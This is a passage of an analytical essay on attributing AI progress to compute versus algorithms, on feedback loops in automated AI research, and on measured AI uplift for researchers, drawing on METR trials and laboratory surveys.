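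Any percentage split depends heavily on the growth rates assumed. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) uses Epoch AI's public dashboard figures of fivefold annual growth in training compute and threefold in algorithmic efficiency. At those rates, compute supplies 59 per cent of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead, compute's share falls to 41 per cent. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the growth of effective compute at a "conservative" tenfold a year, of which training compute supplies about fourfold, or 60 per cent. With the sixfold estimate for efficiency, which the paper also cites, compute's share would be 44 per cent.

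Papers from the second half of 2026 have not narrowed the range. *The Closing Window* (August 2026) gives it as 3-fold to 60-fold.

In October, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pooled several older measurements, including those for image classifiers and for pretraining, and added one for the cost of running a model rather than training it. Adjusted for cheaper hardware, the price of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell about 3.2-fold a year for models that anyone can download. The paper treats this figure's similarity to the pretraining rate as agreement between two measurements of the same thing.

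Byrnes had already argued against that reading. He thinks running costs fell mainly because developers distilled increasingly good large models into small ones, which has little to do with how efficiently they train a large model from scratch. If he is right, the two rates match by coincidence, and neither is evidence for the other.

### What counts as algorithmic progress

Even with perfect measurements, analysts would have to decide which improvements to count as algorithmic. Byrnes sorts them into five groups: changes to the core learning algorithm, methods that let a model handle longer texts, optimisations for particular hardware, better data, and changes that no measure of efficiency captures. He estimates that the core learning algorithm, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, has become less than ten times more efficient since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. If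 he is right, much of what others call algorithmic progress comes from better data or from a few inventions whose benefit grows as models get larger.

Hardware optimisation is the hardest group to attribute. As a laboratory adds chips, the chips spend more time waiting for data from one another, and engineers have to rewrite software to keep them busy. Suppose a laboratory's chips could in theory do 100 units of work, and it uses 60 per cent of that capacity. It then doubles the number of chips. Use drops to 40 per cent, and engineers bring it back up to 60. The extra chips raised output from 60 units to 80, and better software raised it from 80 to 120. The laboratory's records show that training compute doubled, so the whole gain counts as growth in compute, even though engineers supplied two thirds of it.

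If the laboratory also lists the engineers' work as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, an analyst who multiplies the two numbers will conclude that effective compute tripled when it only doubled. Byrnes suspects that Amodei's fourfold rate includes this kind of double counting, because at close to that pace, seven years of work would have made training thousands of times more efficient. His suspicion is plausible, but Byrnes says he has never trained a large language model, and Amodei knows about methods that Anthropic has not published.

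Estimates can also count the same engineering as algorithmic progress. Erdil and Besiroglu describe two ways to estimate a model's training compute. One counts the operations that the network's design and training data require. The other multiplies training time by the chips' theoretical speed and an assumed rate of use, often 30 per cent. If a laboratory raises its actual rate of use, the second method misses the added compute, so the resulting improvement in the model looks algorithmic.

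Byrnes uses nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, to illustrate how the categories might combine. Nanochat costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. He suggests that the 600-fold saving might consist of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from optimisation and 8 from better data. He chose these factors to fit the total rather than measuring them. On a logarithmic scale, they would attribute only a quarter of the saving to learning algorithms. An analyst who measured hardware alone and attributed everything else to algorithms would put the algorithms' share at 72 per cent.

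Reasoning training fits none of the older categories well. A gain in algorithmic efficiency can be measured only if the old method could reach the same capability with enough compute, and it's unclear whether any amount of ordinary pretraining would produce a model that works through long problems the way reasoning models do. Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer, which a comparison of training compute ignores. MIRI's estimate, for example, uses reasoning models' scores at their highest effort setting but generally includes only pretraining compute, so some of the gain it attributes to better algorithms comes from the additional compute spent on answering.

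## Why compute and algorithms cannot be fully separated

Even a perfect measurement of algorithmic efficiency would count part of compute's contribution as algorithmic progress. Some methods improve efficiency more in large training runs than in small ones, so developers get the full benefit only by scaling up. Researchers also use a great deal of compute to find and test new methods.

### Methods that save more at scale

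Suppose a new algorithm saves a factor of 2 at 10²⁰ operations and a factor of 20 at 10²⁴. A developer who moves from the old algorithm at the smaller scale to the new one at the larger scale raises effective compute from 10²⁰ to 20 × 10²⁴, or 200,000-fold. The algorithm's share of the gain depends on which change comes first. It is a factor of 2 if the developer changes the algorithm before scaling up, and a factor of 20 if the developer scales up first.

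| Order of changes | Gain from algorithm | Gain from compute | Algorithm's share of logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm first | 2× | 100,000× | 6% |
| Compute first | 20× | 10,000× | 25% |
| Shapley value | 6.3× | 31,600× | 15% |

Taking logarithms removed the interaction for the invented laboratory, but it doesn't remove this one, because the saving rises from 2-fold to 20-fold only with both the new algorithm and the larger run.

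Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for such methods by training models themselves. Their aim was to find which innovations add up to the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They began with ablations, experiments that swap one modern component for an older one and measure how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss.

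Most components mattered little in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. A newer way of encoding word order improved efficiency by 44 per cent, and changing where the network rescales its internal signals improved it by 87 per cent. Switching between common learning-rate schedules, which set the size of each training adjustment, changed efficiency by less than 5 per cent.

Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, the recurrent design that transformers replaced. The measured improvement was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. If the comparison holds, swapping components one at a time exaggerates what each contributed. They then included published estimates for better data, better tokenizers (the software that splits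 text into tokens) and mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The total was still only about 76-fold, nearly 300 times too small.

They next trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to the lowest loss each design reached with a given amount of compute C:

L = 1.9 + kC^(−α).

Here 1.9 is the loss that no model could remove, and k and α depend on the design. The exponent α was 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal shows that the transformer's compute saving grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute. Each tenfold increase in C nearly doubles the saving. The 7.9-fold saving at a loss of 5.3 rose to 29-fold at a loss of 4.4. Returning four of the transformer's components to early versions lowered its exponent only to 0.089, so the later refinements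 save roughly the same factor at any scale.

The other scale-dependent change they identified was the Chinchilla correction. The earlier rule for balancing model size against training text, from Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, was nearly as good at some smaller scales but increasingly wasteful in large runs. The gains, extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, were as follows.

| Innovation | Saving at 2023 scale | Share of logarithmic gain |
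|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7× | 16% |
| All others in the study | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88 per cent of the logarithmic gain. Part of this gain remains at small scale, since transformers beat LSTMs in small runs too. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the whole gain at 10¹⁶ operations is about 20-fold, which in logarithmic terms is 37 per cent of the gain at 2023 scale. It is also less than the 32-fold improvement they expect from Moore's law over ten years.

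Cunningham and colleagues quote the resulting annual rates as 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. The revised paper gives a lower frontier rate, about 2.1-fold a year between 2012 and 2023. The estimate it was written to explain is 2.8-fold a year. The remaining gap, a factor of 6.5, might come from better data, many small innovations or errors in the extrapolation.

Those errors could be large. The biggest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, which implies a training run of about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations. The table is for a run of 1.3 × 10²² operations, about 65,000 times as many. If the difference between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the total would be 485-fold or 35,860-fold, respectively. Scale-dependent changes would still account for most of it in either case. The LSTMs might also have scaled better with other settings.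 Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, and few have made the same effort for LSTMs.

Other evidence suggests that 88 per cent may be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later papers on mixture-of-experts networks, which Gundlach and colleagues had assumed to save a constant factor of 2 in compute. One paper estimates a 7-fold saving at 10²² operations and the other a 20-fold saving at 10²⁰. The estimates differ, but in both papers the saving grows with compute.

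*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) found that some advances did nothing for its small model or made it slightly worse, while others helped at every size. A researcher who tested the first group only on small models would have discarded them. Reasoning training may also do little for small models, since a model has to solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes. Forethought considers this likely but knows of no experiment that measures how the benefit changes with scale.

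When the efficiency gain from a method depends on scale, there is no single rate of algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that share one design but use more compute each year. Their efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. Because the design never changes, the 63 per cent growth comes entirely from larger training runs.

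### Compute spent on finding methods

Most attributions count only the compute in a model's final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that these runs took 9.6 per cent of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. At two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6 and 12.3 per cent. The rest of the spending went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released.

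The OpenAI total is uncertain because, according to Epoch AI, it comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. The shares also measure spending, and experiments tend to leave chips idle for longer than final runs do, so experiments probably account for less of the arithmetic than of the spending. But final runs at OpenAI would have had to use the chips more than nine times as efficiently as everything else to make up half of the arithmetic. It therefore seems safe to conclude that most research compute goes to work other than final runs, although nobody has published how much of it goes to testing new algorithms.

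Leaving out research compute can greatly change an attribution. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's annual spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion. An analyst who counted only final runs would see compute fall, and would have to credit algorithms with more than all of the improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

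### Ideas that arrive with time or with compute

Compute and calendar time rose together, which makes it hard to tell whether an idea arrived because researchers had another year to think or because they had more chips. Suppose a laboratory's training compute doubles three times a year and its models gain 12 index points a year. A regression with p points per doubling and t points per year has to satisfy

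3p + t = 12.

The data fit p = 4 and t = 0 just as well as p = 1 and t = 9. Compute explains all of the growth in the first case and a quarter of it in the second.

Real data sets include models trained with more or less compute than the trend at the time, so Ho and colleagues could estimate the effects of both compute and algorithms. However, those models differ in the compute used for their final training runs. Total research compute across the field still rises over time, so the regression cannot separate ideas that came from bigger experiments from ideas that came with time alone.

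The models off the trend are not a random sample either. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that laboratories choose how far to scale after seeing how well their methods work in smaller tests. If laboratories with better methods also use more training data, the regression attributes part of the methods' effect to data and understates algorithmic progress. If they use less data because their methods let them succeed with less, the regression overstates algorithmic progress. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45 per cent a year is estimated as 16.5 per cent when the correlation between data and unobserved quality is 0.5, and as 93 per cent when it is −0.5.

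Whitfill suspects that Ho and colleagues overstated progress about ninefold, because their regression gave an exponent on training data of 0.04, whereas controlled experiments put it at around 0.37. Using 0.37 with the same yearly coefficient reduces the estimated annual gain in data efficiency from 2.5-fold to about 10 per cent. Whitfill calls this a first pass, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data.

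### If compute stopped growing

If compute had not grown, the hypothetical laboratory would have kept its two algorithmic doublings only if the new methods worked equally well at the old scale and its researchers could have found them without more chips. A 40 per cent share for algorithms therefore does not mean that 40 per cent of progress would continue if compute stopped growing.

The first condition alone could make a large difference. Using an earlier version of the extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought calculates that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025, as compute grew. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations, it estimates, efficiency would have doubled every 13 months. If the laboratory's two doublings shrank in the same proportion, about 1.1 would remain, or 22 per cent of the original five from both inputs. Even the slower rate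 depends almost entirely on the transformer, so efficiency would grow more slowly still in a period without a comparable invention.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is capability, A the quality of algorithms and T training compute. With T at 8, raising A from 4 to 8 doubles capability from 32 to 64. Raising A from 8 to 800 adds nothing until the laboratory gets more compute.

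They also offer another explanation for the historical pattern. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because their labs were scaling up and had little reason to look for anything else. If compute were frozen, the same researchers would look for methods suited to the scale they had, and progress might slow much less than the historical figures imply.

The effect also depends on which compute stops growing. If a government capped only the size of training runs, laboratories could still buy more chips for experiments, and they might move chips from final runs to research. A halt in all compute growth would restrict both training runs and experiments. Forethought expects a cap on run size to hold back capability for longer than the usual estimate of threefold annual efficiency gains suggests, because much of that gain was available only to developers who kept scaling.

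### Cheap discoveries

Many useful methods took little compute to discover. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 pretraining innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the compute used in the experiments that introduced them. About half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. A quarter needed almost none, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

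The transformer, the innovation that gained most from scale, is the best example of a discovery that took little compute. Its inventors used one machine with eight chips and about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly a three-hundredth of the 2023 training budget in the extrapolation above. The Chinchilla correction suggests that some discoveries need larger experiments, since Kaplan and colleagues got their rule wrong partly because they had derived it from small models.

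Barnett's figures are also minimums for the compute researchers used. They leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, although researchers with less compute might have used it more carefully. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount needed grew about 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, the typical one would need 10²⁴ operations by 2028. Half of the innovations do not necessarily account for half of the gain, since a single one supplies 72 per cent of it in the extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues.

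The two views lead to different predictions about a laboratory whose research compute stays flat while its staff keep working. If new ideas come mainly with time, the compute needed for a fixed, modest capability should keep falling at the old rate. If they depend on compute, the fall should slow. To test this, Whitfill suggests finding events that change a laboratory's compute without changing the quality of its algorithms. A late delivery of chips might qualify.

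To measure scale dependence, developers would need to train old and new methods side by side at many sizes. The benchmark data used in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* include too few suitable models across a wide range of compute to replace this experiment. The largest training runs would be the most informative but also the most expensive, and half of them would use designs that developers have already abandoned.

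## How feedback amplifies growth

Better algorithms produce more capable models, which can then help researchers find better algorithms. How much this loop speeds up progress depends on how strongly each step responds to the one before it and on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

### Jones's research equation

The economist Charles Jones proposed a widely used model of research in 1995, to describe how an economy's stock of ideas grows. With algorithmic efficiency A as the stock of ideas and R as research effort, his equation is

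Ȧ = δ R^λ A^(1−β),

where Ȧ is the amount by which efficiency rises per year and δ is a constant for how productive researchers are. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains the two exponents. λ is at most 1 and represents the "stepping-on-toes effect": twice as many researchers working at once make less than twice as many discoveries, because they duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. β is positive and represents "fishing out", the tendency of later ideas to be harder to find.

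Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

g_A = δ R^λ A^(−β).

More effort raises this rate, and more past progress lowers it. If effort stays constant, growth therefore keeps slowing down. If effort grows at a steady rate g_R, the growth of efficiency rises or falls until the two influences cancel, which happens when λg_R = βg_A. In the long run, then,

g_A = r g_R, where r = λ/β.

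The ratio r, the return to research, is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when effort rises by one per cent. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, for example, r is 2, so each doubling of effort eventually doubles efficiency twice.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that estimating r doesn't require separate estimates of λ and β. As long as efficiency grows at a roughly steady rate, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, make this comparison using the number of human researchers to measure effort. They conclude that AI software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, which would put r above one. But if compute for experiments grew faster than the number of researchers, they have understated the growth of effort, and their r is too high.

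### The amplification formula

Jones's equation needs one addition to include AI's help. The steps below are original arithmetic, not a published result, and the examples use invented numbers.

Suppose outside inputs, such as newly hired researchers and chips that investors pay for, make research effort grow at rate g. AI's help adds another k per cent to effort for every one per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency. Then

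g_R = g + k g_A.

Substituting this into g_A = r g_R gives g_A = r g + r k g_A, and collecting the terms in g_A gives

g_A = r g / (1 − f), where f = r k.

Here f is the loop strength, and r g is the growth that the outside inputs would produce without AI's help. A loop strength of 0.2 multiplies long-run growth by 1.25, 0.6 multiplies it by 2.5, and 0.8 multiplies it by 5.

The formula sums the growth from every pass around the loop. With f at 0.6, one unit of growth from outside inputs makes AI more helpful, which adds 0.6 of a unit. That 0.6 adds another 0.36, and so on, and the sum 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … approaches 2.5. Because the multiplier applies to a growth rate, its effect compounds. If efficiency would triple every year without AI's help, at 2.5 times that growth rate it would rise about 16-fold a year.

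The value of k depends on how much of the research AI can do. In the simplest model of full automation, AI supplies all the research labour and runs on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling its efficiency then doubles the labour it supplies, so k is 1 and f equals r. This is why Eth and Davidson ask whether r is above one. Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion rather than an intelligence explosion, since the equation describes how efficiently AI runs, not how clever it is. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* objects that if quantity could always make up for ability, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading researcher. Its model therefore treats capability separately, as the share of research tasks that AI can do. Before full automation, k has to be estimated from studies of how much AI helps researchers.

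AI's help also makes r harder to measure. An analyst who counts only outside inputs as effort will calculate g_A/g, which equals r/(1 − f), and mistake it for r. If f is 0.2, this overstates the return to research by 25 per cent. The error is small for years in which AI did almost no research, but it will grow as AI does more.

### Why small errors matter near one

Climate scientists use the same formula. For example, a warmer atmosphere holds more water vapour, which traps more heat and warms the atmosphere further. *Feedbacks, Timescales, and Seeing Red* (Roe, 2009) defines the gain as warming with feedback divided by warming without it, and shows that it equals 1/(1 − f). The engineer Harold Black first worked out the idea in 1927 while trying to remove distortion from telephone relays.

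Roe also shows that a small error in f changes the gain by the error times the gain squared. That square is about 1.6 when f is 0.2 and 25 when f is 0.8. In the AI formula, raising f from 0.2 to 0.3 therefore increases the multiplier only from 1.25 to 1.43, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the multiplier from 5 to 10. Lowering f by the same amount has a smaller effect, since going from 0.8 to 0.7 reduces the multiplier only from 5 to 3.3.

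Climate projections have the same problem. Without feedback, a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2°C. Roe uses an average f of 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.13, in line with two comparisons of climate models. The average implies 3.4°C of warming, while values one standard deviation below and above it imply 2.5°C and 5.5°C.

The comparison is limited because the climate formula scales a level and the AI formula scales a growth rate. A one-off rise in carbon dioxide moves the planet to a new stable temperature. Steady growth in outside research inputs keeps raising efficiency, and the gap between the paths with and without feedback keeps widening. The closest equivalent to the climate case would be a one-off doubling of outside research effort. With r at 1 and f at 0.6, this would eventually raise efficiency by 2.5 doublings, compared with one without feedback,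 and growth would then return to its earlier rate.

### How long amplification takes

The formula also assumes that the elasticities behind r and k stay constant for long enough for growth to settle. Suppose that λ and β are both 1, that outside inputs double research effort every year, and that AI begins to help at time zero. Solving Jones's equation shows that after t years, growth is faster by a factor of

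1 / [1 − f(1 − 2^(−t))].

After one year, the factor is what a loop half as strong would produce in the long run.

| Loop strength f | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 0.6 | 1.43 | 1.82 | 2.11 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.67 | 2.5 | 3.33 | 5 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | no limit |
| 1.2 | 2.5 | 10 | past infinity | infinite after 2.6 years |

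Stronger loops take longer to have their full effect. With f at 0.2, growth gets 44 per cent of its eventual boost in the first year, but with f at 0.8 it gets only 17 per cent. Roe finds the same pattern in the climate, where strong positive feedback makes the planet slower to settle. For AI, the long-run multiplier is therefore a poor forecast for the next year or two, even if the estimate of f is right. The value of f is also unlikely to stay the same for several years if AI is learning to do more of the research.

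### Amplification, acceleration and infinity

As Roe points out, positive feedback does not always lead to a runaway. If f is below one, feedback amplifies growth but cannot sustain it without growth in outside inputs. In the example above, suppose the outside inputs stop growing after efficiency growth has reached its long-run rate. Efficiency then grows at 59 per cent of that rate after one year and 22 per cent after five. These percentages are the same for any f below one.

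If f is above one, growth speeds up even when no outside input is growing. If f is exactly one, growth would continue at a constant rate without growth in outside inputs, though economists consider that exact value unlikely.

Infinite capability in finite time is a stronger claim than faster-than-exponential growth. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for the stronger claim, while Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, call any faster-than-exponential growth explosive. The two are easy to confuse because faster-than-exponential growth leads to infinite efficiency in Jones's equation with constant elasticities. This happens in finite time whenever f is above one, and takes 2.6 years in the last row of the table.

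Ord shows that whether capability becomes infinite in finite time depends on the form of the equation. If Ȧ equals A log A, for example, growth is faster than exponential but A is finite at every date. He also objects, more practically, that a real feedback loop takes time, since someone has to train the next model before it can help with research. If the time for one pass, which he calls the generation time, can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of passes fit before any given date. Each pass adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite however large the improvements become.

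Growth can reach infinity only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many passes to fit into a finite period. Ord illustrates this with a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which AI researchers run on the computers they are improving. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. If a doubling could never take less than a month, growth would still become extremely fast, but it would be exponential, with speed doubling once a month.

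In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite, but he thinks such a model can still be useful if it fits a large part of the path before something stops the growth. The simulation is therefore better evidence that growth could accelerate sharply within those years than evidence of how the acceleration would end.

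Some measures of capability could become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. Ord compares METR's time horizon to the average time a machine runs before it fails. If a model never failed at the kinds of task in METR's test, its time horizon would be infinite, but it might still lack abilities the test doesn't measure. He adds that an infinite time horizon wouldn't by itself speed up the next pass around the loop.

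### Several loops at once

Cunningham and colleagues represent the system as a graph in which each arrow leads from an input to what it helps produce. Each arrow has an elasticity, and the strength of a path is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose one per cent more algorithmic efficiency raises capability by 0.5 per cent, and one per cent more capability raises the yearly gain in efficiency by 0.6 per cent. The path from efficiency through capability to the yearly gain in efficiency then has a strength of 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3.

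Where several paths connect the same two quantities, their strengths add. Past progress also affects the yearly addition directly, with an elasticity of 1 − β in Jones's equation. If this elasticity is 0.5, the total is 0.8. If the total exceeds one, efficiency accelerates without outside help, because the yearly additions grow faster, in percentage terms, than efficiency itself.

The loop strength f is the strength of the path through AI divided by β, which is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, not the total of 0.8. Because f and the total pass one at the same point, either can show whether acceleration is self-sustaining, but only f belongs in the amplification formula. Using 0.8 there would give a multiplier of 5 instead of 2.5.

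Adding up the paths is enough only when efficiency is the one thing that accumulates. Laboratories also accumulate chips and data, and each stock can help the others grow. Cunningham and colleagues therefore use a condition from Davidson and colleagues and arrange the elasticities in a matrix. Each entry is the percentage rise in yearly additions to one stock when another stock is one per cent larger. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the matrix's largest, or dominant, eigenvalue is above one. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a combination of quantities whose proportions it leaves unchanged.

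Cunningham and colleagues apply this to two kinds of efficiency, one for training models and one for running them. Suppose, for illustration, that a one per cent increase in either kind raises additions to that kind by 0.6 per cent and additions to the other by 0.5 per cent. Neither could accelerate alone, but if both are one per cent larger, additions to each rise by 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 per cent. The dominant eigenvalue is 1.1, so together they accelerate. If the cross-effect were only 0.3 per cent, the eigenvalue would be 0.9 and growth would fade without outside inputs.

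For a model that includes the economy, the condition becomes a sum of three terms that has to exceed one.

- **Core loop:** how much better algorithms raise capability, multiplied by how much capability speeds up algorithmic research. The product is divided by β, as before, to allow for ideas becoming harder to find.
- **Training compute and data:** how much capability raises economic output, multiplied by how much the extra compute and data that this output pays for raise capability. This loop doesn't involve algorithmic research at all. A company could in principle accelerate by earning more and training larger models with the same methods.
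- **Compute for research:** how much capability raises output, multiplied by how much the resulting experimental and inference compute speeds up algorithmic research, and by how much better algorithms raise capability. This product is also divided by β.

Output can mean a country's GDP or a single company's revenue. The condition assumes that the stocks of compute and data each grow one-for-one with output in the long run. If greater capability did not raise output, the two economic terms would be zero and only the core loop would remain.

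With constant elasticities, the sum of the three terms takes the place of f. Long-run growth in capability is the growth that outside inputs would produce without feedback, divided by one minus the sum. A loop too weak to sustain acceleration by itself can still matter, because it may raise the sum above one. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50 per cent chance of being strong enough by itself, improvements in chip technology 65 per cent and growth in chip production 80 per cent. These figures are judgements rather than measurements, but if the loops reinforce one another, they are more likely to sustain acceleration together than separately.

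### Why feedbacks have no unique shares

The combined effect of several feedback loops on growth is not the sum of their separate effects, even though their strengths add. For example, a research loop with a strength of 0.4 and a revenue loop with a strength of 0.2 have a combined strength of 0.6.

| Loops at work | Long-run growth, relative to no feedback |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 |
| Research only | 1.67 |
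| Revenue only | 1.25 |
| Both | 2.5 |

Together the loops add 1.5 to the original growth of 1. Removing the research loop would reduce growth from 2.5 to 1.25, a loss of 1.25. Removing the revenue loop would reduce it to 1.67, a loss of 0.83. These losses total 2.08, more than the 1.5 that feedback added, because each loop also amplifies the growth from the other. In Roe's more extreme climate example, one feedback alone would multiply warming by 1.5 and another alone would double it, but together they multiply it by 6.

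The Shapley value would split the added growth of 1.5 into 0.96 for the research loop and 0.54 for the revenue loop, or 64 and 36 per cent. Dividing it in proportion to loop strength gives nearly the same result in this case, 67 and 33 per cent.

Dividing growth between feedback and the outside inputs is even harder. Growth accounting splits the 2.5 into 1 from outside inputs (40 per cent), 0.4 × 2.5 = 1 from the research loop (40 per cent) and 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 from the revenue loop (20 per cent). If the outside inputs stopped growing, all growth would eventually fade, including the 60 per cent attributed to the loops, because the combined loop strength is only 0.6 and the loops would have nothing to amplify.

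Even the effect of a single loop depends on what else may change when it is removed. If compute keeps growing as fast as it did with both loops, growth without the research loop is 1.5, with 1 from outside inputs and 0.5 from compute bought with revenue, so the research loop multiplies growth by 2.5/1.5, or 1.67. If slower progress also reduces revenue and purchases of compute, growth without the research loop is only 1.25, and the loop multiplies growth by 2. Roe warns that gains calculated against different baselines are not directly comparable. Readers could work out either figure if a laboratory published the two loop strengths and said which inputs it took as given.

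## AI assistance in AI research

Laboratories do not publish how much their AI models help them develop the next ones, so outsiders have to estimate each step separately: how much a better model raises output per researcher, how much that speeds up research, how much faster research improves algorithms, and how much better algorithms improve the next model. Most measurements cover the first step, and much of the gain at that step does not carry through to the next model.

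### Trials and surveys of uplift

The cleanest evidence on uplift, the factor by which AI raises a person's output, comes from randomized trials. Between February and June 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers do 246 tasks from their own projects and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. According to an update by METR (2026), tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent. The developers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster. Models have since improved too much for the slowdown to apply to current work, but the 40-point gap between belief and measurement is a good reason to distrust later self-reports.

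In August 2025, METR started a larger trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had been in the first trial, tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For the 47 newcomers, tasks took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

METR thinks these figures are unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of those who did join held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made reluctant developers harder to keep. The trial therefore missed many cases where AI helps most, and this problem will get worse as AI improves.

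An easier method is to study how people already use AI. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold, but they apply only to tasks that people had chosen to give to Claude. METR presents the method as a way to find an upper bound.

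Such estimates tend to be too high because people change what they work on. If AI can build an interactive chart in ten minutes, a researcher may ask for one that would never have been worth a day's work to build by hand. The chart then counts as a day saved, even though it was worth only ten minutes of work or a little more.

In *My picture of the present in AI*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, separates two questions. The first is how much longer people's current work would take without AI, which he thinks might be 3 to 20 times at leading laboratories in April 2026. The second is how much faster people would have to work without AI to be as productive as they are with it, which he put at about 1.6 times for research engineering. The second question is the relevant one for a research loop because it concerns the value of the work rather than its volume.

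METR (2026) found a similar gap when it surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could check public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. The sample also isn't representative, since only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part.

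Anthropic's staff surveys have given higher figures with less detail. According to METR, fewer than 20 people took part in the surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and 130 answered a Slack poll about Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic published the Mythos poll in April 2026, and respondents reported about a fourfold uplift. By October, staff using the best internal model reported being around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express.

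These numbers deserve little weight. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the survey cited there provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also regards the October polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and an individual's gain is not the same as the company's. The rise from 4 to 12 probably means that the newer models help more, but it doesn't show that they help three times as much.

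### What eight times as much code implies

Records of code avoid asking people to imagine working without AI. Fortune (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own account, Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the company's merged code. Anthropic also claims that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did before coding agents. These figures are also self-reported, but they come from counts rather than impressions.

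Producing eight times as much code does not mean doing eight times as much research. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of code has become the constraint at Anthropic, an example of Amdahl's law. If a researcher spends half the day coding, and the other half's work is just as necessary and takes as long as before, even instant coding can only double their output.

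In a METR note, Kwa (2026) argues that the code figures nevertheless imply an uplift above two for the average Anthropic researcher. His simplest model is

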